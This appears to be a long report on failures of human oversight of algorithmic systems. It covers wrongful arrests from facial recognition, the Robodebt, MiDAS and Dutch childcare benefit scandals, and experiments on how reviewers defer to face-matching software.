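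Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, says she had never been to North Dakota when police there sought her arrest for bank fraud. Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* traces the mistake to a search by police in West Fargo, which neighbours Fargo but has its own force. The officers ran the photograph on a fake ID through Clearview, which returned Lipps as a possible match. They lacked the evidence to charge anyone in their own case but shared the result with Fargo detectives.

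Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted in March 2026 that Fargo detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also run a face search on the surveillance pictures of the woman in the bank. He explained in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that a person who uses a fake ID isn't necessarily the person in its photograph. A reviewer could therefore have correctly matched the face on the ID to Lipps's own photograph and still have had the wrong suspect.

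Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that a Fargo detective went back to the surveillance video and compared it with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph. The detective wrote in court documents that Lipps's facial features, body type and hairstyle appeared to match, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*, which also reports that nobody from the Fargo police contacted her before the arrest. The local prosecutor's office reviewed the case, and a judge signed the warrant on 1 July 2025.

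Lipps's court-appointed lawyer obtained bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. This evidence led the authorities to agree to dismiss the charges on 23 December, and she left jail the next day.

The false lead may not explain all 163 days. Lipps spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail before her transfer, and Fargo police say they couldn't determine whether the delay was due to her contesting extradition or to a probation violation. Her lawyers say North Dakota officials received an email about her arrest on the day it happened.

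Lipps sued the city and a detective in September 2026. A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) summarises her claim that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the video. The police have admitted errors in their investigation but have not cleared her, and they say prosecutors could still refile the charges.

The Fargo Police Department's first formal policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), addresses several of these failures. Investigators should submit all the images from an incident. They may no longer use another police force's search system, and a supervisor must check that independent evidence supports the match before the case goes to a prosecutor.

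But the policy also lists a "review of open social media accounts" as a way to substantiate an identity. The detective in Lipps's case had already looked at hers. Posts can provide independent evidence by showing where someone was on a particular day, but a profile picture only allows another comparison of faces.

### Killinger and Choudhury: meeting the suspect

In September 2023, the face recognition system at the Peppermill casino in Reno flagged Jason Killinger, a delivery driver, as a "100% match" for a man the casino had banned for sleeping on the premises. Security staff stopped Killinger and called the police, so the officer who had to judge the match could see him in person.

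In body camera footage quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, Officer Richard Jager considered the software's result, the pictures and Killinger's driving licence, and concluded that they all showed one man with two IDs in different names. Killinger says he tried to show other identification, a pay stub and his vehicle registration, and that police accused him of getting a fake licence from a friend at the licensing office. His fingerprints eventually cleared him.

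A licence in another name should have counted heavily against the match. Because Jager assumed the match was right, he took the licence as a sign of further wrongdoing. On that assumption, almost any document Killinger produced could have made him look more guilty. Jager had the relevant information and the authority to release Killinger, so the failure was in how he interpreted the evidence.

In March 2026, a federal judge granted Jager qualified immunity for the arrest but allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant. Other claims against Jager, including malicious prosecution and fabrication of evidence, continue. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* covers Killinger's broader allegation that untrained officers made thousands of unlawful arrests based on such matches. Jager has testified that, after training, he would not make the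 same decision again.

Alvi Choudhury's solicitor, Gould, describes his case in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*. Thames Valley Police were looking for a burglar in Milton Keynes, and a search of custody photographs matched a CCTV still to Choudhury. Officers reviewed the match and asked Hampshire police to arrest him in Southampton, more than 100 miles away. But the officers who came to interview him quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture.

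Choudhury had no convictions, and his photograph was more than four years old. Police had it only because they had wrongly arrested him once before. His clean record and the distance were both good reasons to make further inquiries, though neither proves much. Gould represents Choudhury in his claim against the police, so this is one side's account.

Officers recognised the mistake soon after meeting Woodruff, Williams and Choudhury, but all three had already been detained. Police could require the arresting officer to compare the suspect's face with the original image before making the arrest, and to call the investigator if they differ. This would take a few minutes, but Killinger's arrest shows that it wouldn't always work. The officer would also need authority to delay the arrest, which Detective Oliver believed she lacked in Woodruff's case.

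### Arrests without other evidence

In a January 2025 investigation, Washington Post reporters reviewed detailed records on the use of face searches by 23 American police departments. Fifteen of these departments, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by the software despite having no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of the 15 had policies that required officers to corroborate a match.

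The 23 departments were not a random sample, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of American departments do this. Some of the people arrested were probably guilty. But the investigation didn't start from cases that had gone wrong, so it is better evidence that officers often ignore corroboration policies than a list of wrongful arrests is.

The reporters also examined the eight wrongful arrests then publicly known. They concluded that police could probably have ruled out most of those arrested through basic police work, such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos.

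### How many wrongful arrests there have been

Counts of American wrongful arrests published in 2026 range from nine to 15, mostly because the known total kept rising and some articles used older figures. In March, the ACLU described Lipps's case as the twelfth, according to KVRR's *ACLU says police need to put in more work to their investigations*. In April, ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler listed 14. The ACLU's count reached 15 in June, apparently because it added the case of Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man who spent nearly three months in a Florida jail.

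At least two more people belong on the list, bringing the total to at least 17. Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit over his arrest in Kentucky survived a motion to dismiss in November 2026, although he has yet to prove his allegations about the police. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent cheque, and the Washington Post included him in its eight cases.

The total also depends on what counts as a case. The ACLU includes Killinger, although a casino rather than the police ran the search. It omits Willie Lynch, whom police in Jacksonville arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale. Lynch maintained that the software had misidentified him, but he couldn't get enough information about the search to challenge it properly.

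Cases can take years to emerge, so a rising total doesn't mean that police are making more mistakes. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, was arrested in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026.

Her case also suggests why other mistakes may stay hidden. A bank investigator emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search. The bank investigator told police in one county that software had identified Williams, but told police in two others only that the suspect had been "recognized" as her. A detective in either of those two counties might not have known there was a software result to check, and the defence would have been even less likely to find out.

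Police can also discover a mistake without making it public. The AI Incident Database summarises court testimony from a Reno detective who concluded that Jager had wrongly jailed Killinger. She said she was ordered not to write a report about it.

Calculating an error rate from the 17 known wrongful arrests requires the total number of arrests that followed a face search, and the United States has no national count. The rate would be 1.7% if there were 1,000 such arrests and 0.017% if there were 100,000. The true number of wrongful arrests is also probably higher than 17.

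### The police's reply

Police argue that critics count the failures of face searches and ignore their successes. In 2018, for example, police in Maryland used a face search to identify the man who had killed five people at the offices of the Capital Gazette newspaper and was refusing to give his name.

Face recognition can also help clear a suspect. Hill reported in the New York Times in 2022 on Andrew Conlyn, a Florida man who was charged with vehicular homicide because prosecutors believed he had been driving in a fatal crash. His lawyers used Clearview to find a passer-by who had pulled him from the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the charge. The search was useful because it led to a witness, so Conlyn's lawyers didn't have to rely on the match itself as evidence.

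Even in the Fargo case, the software may have been more useful once police searched the right images. After the mistake became known, the department sent the surveillance pictures to North Dakota's state intelligence centre, which returned other potential suspects. No one has yet established whether any of them committed the frauds.

These examples are a good argument for allowing face searches, but not for arresting people on the match alone. When the match is right, police can often find other evidence, such as phone records or stolen property. A strict corroboration rule would still prevent some correct arrests, because sometimes no other evidence exists. Reported successes, like reported wrongful arrests, are not a representative sample for judging reliability, since police are more likely to publicise a solved murder than a search that led nowhere.

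### What happened in Detroit

Detroit police made three of the known wrongful arrests: those of Michael Oliver, Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff. In June 2024, the city settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000, a sum given by ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026), and agreed to the ban, described earlier, on seeking an arrest warrant based only on a match and a lineup. The ACLU, which represented him, announced the other main terms:

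- Police may not put someone in a lineup because of a match unless independent and reliable evidence also links that person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit its cases since 2017 in which officers used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant.
- A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

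The restriction on lineups directly addresses the lookalike problem. A witness who has picked the software's candidate may sincerely remember that face as the culprit's, and a later check can't easily undo that memory. Under the new rules, police could not have shown Williams's photograph to the contractor without first finding other evidence against him.

Detroit's searches then became rare. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* gives totals of 136 in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. The settlement probably contributed, but it can't explain the whole decline, because searches had already fallen by about a quarter between 2021 and 2023, and half of 2024 had passed before the city signed. Woodruff's lawsuit had also brought the department bad publicity in 2023.

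Fewer searches probably meant fewer wrongful arrests, even if the new rules did not improve the reviewers' work or make each search safer. Suppose one search in 100 led to a wrongful arrest both before and after the settlement. Detroit could then expect one wrongful arrest from its 100 searches in 2023, but with only nine searches in 2025, it would have a 91% chance of making none.

The decline may also have deprived police of leads. One of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. Detroit ran 91 fewer searches that year than in 2023, and if those would have succeeded at the same rate, the department gave up about ten leads a year. Some of those leads might have been false. Victoria Camille, a member of the department's oversight board, considers the low numbers a good thing and wants face searches to remain a last resort.

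If the audit establishes how many of the earlier warrants named the wrong person, it could provide better evidence about the reviewers than the search totals do. Detroit could then check its newer cases the same way and compare the two error rates. But at nine searches a year and one wrongful arrest per 100 searches, the department would need about 11 years of new cases to expect one wrongful arrest.

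## Official inquiries into automated debt and fraud enforcement

In several wrongful arrests that followed face matches, police realised the mistake soon after meeting the suspect. When an agency demands money by letter, no official has to meet the person, and one bad rule can produce thousands of false debts before anyone opens a file. Official inquiries have closely examined three such schemes. Robodebt in Australia removed staff from most cases, and MiDAS in Michigan removed them from some. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials reviewed the files, but nobody told them why software had selected those files.

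### Robodebt and income averaging

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. Employers, however, gave the tax office a single total for a longer period, often the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, explains how the department used that total:

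1. It took the person's annual pay from tax records.
2. It divided the pay evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If they didn't show this, it demanded repayment.

Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

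| Each fortnight on benefits | Actual | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$5,850. The department often added a 10% penalty automatically, which would bring it to A$6,435.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady earnings all year, and it can favour the recipient. Under the same rules, a person who earns nothing one fortnight and A$800 the next is due A$650 in total, but averaging would give A$700. Averaging does the most damage to people who work for part of the year and claim for the rest, and having work for only part of the year is a common reason to need unemployment benefits.

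*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's first report on the scheme, describes the case of Ms H, who left a job in November 2010, claimed benefits and told the welfare service that she had stopped work. Six years later, the system spread her pay over the whole financial year and produced a debt of A$5,874.53. She sent in bank statements and her employment contract. The compliance officer who reviewed her case had this evidence but still agreed with the system, wrongly deciding that she had worked there all year. A debt collector wrote to her nine days later. Her debt was eventually reduced to zero.

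### What staff had checked before 2015

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. According to Glenn, this produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. An officer asked the recipient for payslips and, if these didn't settle the matter, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Guidelines allowed the officer to average annual earnings only after trying "every possible means" of finding the actual figures.

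Before Robodebt, a discrepancy was a reason to investigate, but under the scheme it became sufficient grounds for a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. The department stopped asking employers for records and left recipients to obtain them, even though some had worked for businesses that no longer existed.

Without the officers' checks, the department could pursue far more people. It planned about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, almost 40 times the old annual number. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the overview from the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. According to that overview, the department was sending 20,000 notifications a week from September 2016, which matched the number of people staff had previously investigated in a year. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. By late January 2017, the department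 had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The lack of human review was only part of the problem. For a year from July 2015, before the online system opened, staff applied the new method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. They could listen to people who got in touch, which Glenn considers an important advantage over the website. But if someone didn't respond, the department could still raise a debt based on the employer's total. The old process gave better protection mainly because officers gathered new information, so it in effect required corroboration as well as human review.

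People could also ask for a review afterwards, and some won. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of debts because averaging couldn't by itself prove what someone had earned. According to the royal commission's overview, the department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but otherwise ignored its reasoning. The faulty rule therefore stayed in place for everyone else. Other recipients were unlikely to hear about the decisions, because the department didn't appeal and the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions.

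In September 2019, Australia's Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The Federal Court made a similar declaration that November, when the government settled a case brought by a welfare recipient named Amato. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

A court approved a further class action settlement in June 2026, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In September, Parliament passed a bill to exempt the new payments from tax and benefit income tests. About 125,000 people stand to benefit, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

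### MiDAS and its two error rates

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system could determine that someone had committed fraud and impose a penalty without staff involvement.

Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reconstructs how MiDAS worked from court documents and interviews with lawyers. The system searched employers' and claimants' records for signs of fraud, then sent a questionnaire to an online mailbox that people might have had no reason to check. They had 10 days to respond before the system sent a letter charging them with fraud. After a 30-day appeal period, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

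The agency later reviewed its fraud findings and published separate results for cases the computer had decided alone and cases with some staff involvement.

| | Computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Interim results | 20,965 of 22,427 reversed (93%) | 6,872 of 14,454 reversed (47.5%) |
| Final results | About 85% of 40,195 reversed | About 44% of 22,589 reversed |

The widely quoted 93% is thus an interim figure, based on the counts in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The interim figure for staff cases comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), although the Associated Press (2017) reported it as about 44% on the same day.

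Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) applies the 85% reversal rate to all 62,784 cases in the review. That can't be right, because MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) gives a much lower overall rate, and the AI Incident Database puts the number of wrong findings at about 44,000. The figures are consistent if 85% is the rate for the 40,195 cases that the computer decided alone. That would mean about 34,200 reversals in those cases and about 9,800 among the 22,589 staff cases, or roughly 44% of the staff cases.

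This is the closest any of the three inquiries comes to directly comparing decisions made with and without a human. The same agency used the same software in the same period, then rechecked both groups itself. If the two groups had started out alike, the gap between them would show that staff prevented many false accusations.

The computer and staff cases probably weren't alike. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) reports that the staff cases also involved contact with the claimant. People who never saw the questionnaire may have ended up in the computer group by default, with nothing on file to contradict the accusation. Some of the gap may therefore be due to the claimants' answers rather than the officers' judgement, though getting those answers is part of a good reviewer's job.

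Arithmetic also suggests a difference between the groups. If 85% of the flags that reached staff were wrong, as in the computer group, staff would have had to stop about 86% of the wrong flags, and none of the right ones, to bring the share down to 44%. That rate would be surprisingly high for officers who still approved thousands of cases that the agency later reversed. The review can't settle the question because it covered only findings of fraud, and nobody counted the flags that staff dismissed.

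The groups also changed during the review. In May 2017 the agency described about 28,000 staff cases, but the final total was 22,589, so it must have reclassified or dropped some. The review left out everyone who had appealed. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), a state audit had found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding.

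In 72% of the interim reversals among staff cases, the agency had averaged someone's wages over a three-month quarter and concluded that they were working in weeks when they claimed benefits. This is essentially the Robodebt mistake, and the US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Without those cases, the reversal rate would have been about 20% instead of 47.5%. Many officers may have followed the agency's rules and still accused an innocent person, because the averaging rule was wrong.

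A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed the averaging cases unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers were often reluctant to provide one. Some claimants whose cases were reversed may have been working in the weeks they claimed for, but the agency couldn't prove it.

Michigan stopped issuing computer-only fraud findings in August 2015. It later banned them by law (Associated Press, 2017) and accepted the same restriction in a federal settlement. The agency said it would refund US$20.8 million. A federal appeals court concluded that MiDAS "did not allow for a fact-based adjudication". A class action ended in a further US$20 million settlement (University of Michigan, 2024), for which people had waited almost nine years.

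The ban addresses the group of cases with the higher error rate. A rule requiring only some staff involvement would have permitted all 22,589 other cases, in which the agency reversed nearly half of its findings.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. For more than a decade, it wrongly pursued parents for fraud, partly by using a risk classification model that scored applications for the likelihood of errors. The model was self-learning and adjusted its scoring as it processed more cases. Applications with the highest scores went to an official for manual review.

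Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials knew a parent was under suspicion but received no information about why the application had scored highly.

The officials knew that the model had rated every file they reviewed as high-risk, so withholding its reasons did not make their review independent. Had they known the reasons, they might have taken some flags less seriously. For example, the model used nationality as one of its indicators, and an official who learned that a parent had scored highly partly for not being Dutch would have known that this was no evidence of fraud.

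Officials could then come to treat a flag as evidence. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) reports the parliamentary inquiry's findings that parents often didn't know why their payments had stopped and that the tax authority refused to give them its evidence or reasoning. Parents had to clear themselves of an unexplained accusation. Officials could treat even a missing signature as confirmation, and the authority often reclaimed the whole allowance.

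Suppose one in five applications has a missing signature or a similar fault. Officials who search 1,000 flagged files will find about 200 faults and may conclude that the model works well. They would find about as many in 1,000 files chosen at random, but they would know this only if they also checked some unflagged files.

The tax authority also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and being on it raised a parent's risk score, as Against Child Trafficking's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* explains. An official who saw both the blacklist entry and the high score might have counted the same unproven suspicion twice, much as a witness's choice from a lineup can seem to confirm the face match that put the suspect there.

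In the childcare benefits scandal, the highest Dutch administrative court upheld rulings against parents for years, which the head of the country's data protection authority later called "of an unprecedented seriousness", according to DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

Some parents came under suspicion because the authority was investigating their childcare agency, not because the model had flagged them, so the model can't explain the whole scandal. Very harsh repayment rules would have ruined some families however officials had selected them.

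More than 20,000 parents in the Netherlands were falsely accused. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The government, which had promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each, resigned the next month. The data protection authority found the tax authority's use of dual nationality unlawful and discriminatory and fined it €2.75 million, as reported in IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

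### No reviewer, or a reviewer without the facts

A missing reviewer is easier to detect and prohibit than an uninformed one. An auditor can tell from a system's design that nobody sees a case before a debt notice goes out, and in Europe Article 22 of the GDPR restricts such fully automated decisions. The Dutch officials did take part in the process, so an outsider could have discovered how little they knew only by asking what was on their screens.

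An uninformed reviewer can also make matters worse for the person affected. A parent who complains that a computer made a mistake may be told that an official has examined the file, and a court may give that official's opinion some weight. The Australian recipients didn't initially have to overcome an official's opinion.

The remedies also differ. The Dutch officials needed the reasons for each flag and some way to test them. Most Robodebt cases needed payroll records, because a new reviewer with only the averaged figure could not have made a better-founded decision than the software. In Michigan, the agency also needed someone with the authority to reject wage averaging, which an officer handling one case at a time probably lacked.

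### What the inquiries leave out

Governments hold inquiries into programmes that failed rather than ones that worked, so these three cases, like the reports of wrongful arrests, can't establish how often review fails or how many similar failures reviewers have prevented elsewhere. They also lack a good baseline. Glenn doesn't give an error rate for the debts that Australian officers raised before 2015, so the old process looks better because of its procedures rather than its measured results.

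Hindsight is another problem. The royal commission concluded in 2023 that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed Robodebt in early 2017, when its unfairness became apparent. Yet Glenn was investigating at that time and was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had.

Glenn based his reassurance partly on the fact that about 20% of the people the department contacted turned out to owe nothing, roughly the same share as under the manual process. But the other 80% were not comparable. Before 2015, an officer had normally looked for the person's actual earnings before raising a debt, while under Robodebt the 80% included people who had never replied. Glenn did suggest a better test, checking a large sample of debts, including those of people who hadn't responded.

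Officials also misled Glenn during his investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that Serena Wilson, a senior civil servant, had done so intentionally. It also found that Mark Withnell had misled officials who were preparing the original proposal for Cabinet in 2015. It cleared the other four people, including former minister Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct. For two years, ministers and officials cited Glenn's report as proof that Robodebt was lawful, so an inquiry into a scheme that is still running can itself give the scheme approval without proper scrutiny.

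### Reforms and newer schemes

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations on automation, calling for a consistent legal framework, a clear route to review, plain explanations, published business rules and a body to audit automated decisions. Neither requires a person to check a decision before it takes effect, although a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." Published rules could still have helped a great deal, because an outside expert could have spotted the flaw in averaging without seeing individual cases.

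The Australian government agreed to consider the framework and the audit body. An opinion piece in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that nothing had changed. It also described newer systems for assessing people's needs in which a reviewer who recognises a mistake cannot correct it, but can only order another assessment and let the system decide again. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* is more positive about the reforms, arguing that they protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes.

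Australia has since had a smaller failure of a similar kind. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the automated system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. A 2022 change in the law had given officials discretion over whether to cancel someone's payments, which in effect required a human to consider the person's circumstances. The agencies didn't change their process to allow for this, and 964 people lost their payments. In October 2026, the government invited more than 50,000 people to seek compensation for unlawful suspensions of welfare payments, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026).

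In another Dutch case, the student finance agency used an algorithm to help choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The data protection authority found the algorithm discriminatory in November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. In May 2026, a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported. A halt would stop the profiling from flagging people, so protection would no longer depend on officials recognising which flags were unfounded.

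## Controlled experiments on people checking algorithmic outputs

Unlike inquiries and reports of wrongful arrests, experiments can measure what share of wrong outputs reviewers stop, because the experimenters choose the outputs and know which are wrong. Experimenters can also give the same case to people with and without the algorithm's answer, which separates the answer's influence from the difficulty of the case. Most of these experiments took place in laboratories or online, but one took place in a working court.

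### Reading a candidate list

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested Australian Passport Office staff on lists of possible matches like those they used at work. Software searched more than a million passport photographs for the eight faces most like an applicant's. Participants had 18 seconds to decide which of the eight, if any, was the applicant. The applicant appeared in half of the lists.

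| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69% |
| Passport officers who routinely checked such lists | 24 | 48% |
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 48% |

Individual passport officers scored between 20% and 85%. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. The officers had worked in passports for eight years on average, but those with more experience did no better.

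The examiners did better because they picked fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was on the list, they were as likely as anyone else to say the applicant wasn't there. For an arrest, avoiding wrong picks matters more than avoiding missed matches, because picking the wrong face puts an innocent person under suspicion.

The test was hard because the two photographs of an adult applicant were almost ten years apart and the software had searched a huge database for lookalikes. But passport officers also made mistakes with a person in front of them. In White, Kemp and colleagues' *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), they accepted 14% of people who presented a photograph of someone else.

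In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 American adults surveillance pictures of real suspects, each with three candidates whom a face search had supposedly found. The candidates were all presumably innocent and didn't look much like the suspects, and participants could answer "none of them". Still, 74% of participants picked a candidate in one task and 57% did in the other.

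### Why independent judgements are worth combining

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) asked people to compare difficult pairs of photographs. Participants had up to three months, except for students, who completed the test in one sitting. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "different people" to "same person". The researchers scored them using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

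| Judge | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, trained for quicker comparisons | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers, who have a natural talent for faces | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm, from 2017 | 0.96 |
| Oldest algorithm, from 2015 | 0.68 |

When Phillips and colleagues averaged one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's score, the median AUC reached 1. Averaging two examiners' ratings was less accurate. No participant saw the algorithm's score before giving their own rating.

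Averaging works because independent mistakes partly cancel out. A hairstyle may mislead one judge and the lighting may mislead the other. If two judges have the same sensitivity *d′* and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of their ratings has a sensitivity of *d′*√(2/(1 + *r*)). The table applies this formula to judges with a *d′* of 1.39, a typical figure for untrained people, and assumes that they have no bias towards either answer.

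| Correlation between the two judges' errors | Sensitivity of the average | Share of pairs judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical errors, so no gain) | 1.39 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 21% |
| 0 (independent errors) | 1.97 | 16% |

If two judges' errors are independent and their ratings count equally, the average beats the better judge only when the weaker one has at least 41% of the better one's sensitivity. This fits Phillips and colleagues' finding that combining the 2015 algorithm's ratings with an examiner's didn't help.

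Algorithms are now often more accurate than the people checking them. They have improved greatly since 2017, and two research systems in the recent experiments below made no mistakes on the test photographs. Adding an ordinary officer's opinion to the output of such a system could make the combined answer worse unless the officer's opinion counted for less. This applies only to comparing good photographs, because an officer can still contribute evidence that isn't in the picture.

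### Seeing the machine's answer first

Police usually have a reviewer decide after seeing the software's conclusion, rather than averaging independent ratings. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured how such a conclusion affects the reviewer. They analysed answers from 343 volunteers, each of whom compared 12 pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw a label beside each pair, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

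| Label | False matches rejected | True matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 30% |
| "Same person" | 75% | 28% |
| "Different people" | 83% | 34% |

Howard and colleagues found that the labels changed how much resemblance people required before answering "same person", but didn't make them measurably worse at telling faces apart. The difference between the two labels is statistically clear, but the difference between the "same person" label and no label is less certain. Volunteers accepted 19% of the false matches even without a label, so much of the problem was the difficulty of the task.

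Showing reviewers the software's result first can undo the gain from combining their judgement with it. Suppose face-matching software wrongly rates two strangers as a match. A reviewer who hasn't seen that result may well reject the pair, but one who has will tend to rate the faces as more alike. If the agency then treats the software's result and the reviewer's judgement as separate evidence, it counts the software's mistake twice.

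An algorithm's decision influences people more when the faces are harder to compare. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger effect when the faces were masked. A blurred still from a shop camera might have a similar effect, although the study didn't test that.

### Following too much and too little

Reviewers who accept the software's errors also reject many of its correct answers. In Mueller, Hancock and colleagues' *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), Londoners compared 160 pairs of faces with help from a system that got every pair right. The researchers told them it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. The help improved their answers, but none of the 110 participants accepted all of the system's answers.

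*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 participants each judged 78 pairs of faces alone, then saw a system's answer and decided again. The system was right on 72 pairs and wrong on six, and participants knew its overall accuracy. After they saw the system's answers, their accuracy rose from 65% to 79%, still below the system's 92%. On the six pairs where the system was wrong, their accuracy fell.

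The published figures allow an estimate of the catch rate and the wrongful override rate before and after participants saw the system's answer.

| | First answer, without the system | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the system when it was wrong (catch rate) | About 45% | About 27% |
| Disagreed with the system when it was right (wrongful override rate) | About 33% | About 17% |

Both rates fell, so participants deferred more without getting much better at knowing when to defer. At these final rates, reviewers in an agency where 7.7% of outputs were wrong would reduce the share of wrong actions only to about 6.8%, and would stop one justified action in six. The estimate is rough because it combines false matches with missed ones, and only false matches lead to wrongful arrests.

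This helps to reconcile research finding that people trust algorithms too much with research finding that they trust them too little, since the same reviewer can do both. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would raise both rates in the table, and telling them to trust the system would lower both. To improve decisions, an agency has to give reviewers a way to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

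### Advice about people's conduct

Research on automation bias began mostly in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?*, a 1999 paper by Linda Skitka and colleagues, describes an experiment using a simulated flight task in which some participants had a computer aid that was usually right. Those participants missed events when the aid did not flag them, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

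In 2019, Ben Green, who wrote the survey of oversight policies described earlier, and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict how defendants would behave before trial. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they couldn't judge how accurate the score was. Seeing it also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

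In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer to algorithms. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and attributed it to either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no automation bias. In a second study, they found a pattern they call selective adherence, in which participants were more willing to accept a poor rating when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the rating came from an algorithm or a human expert.

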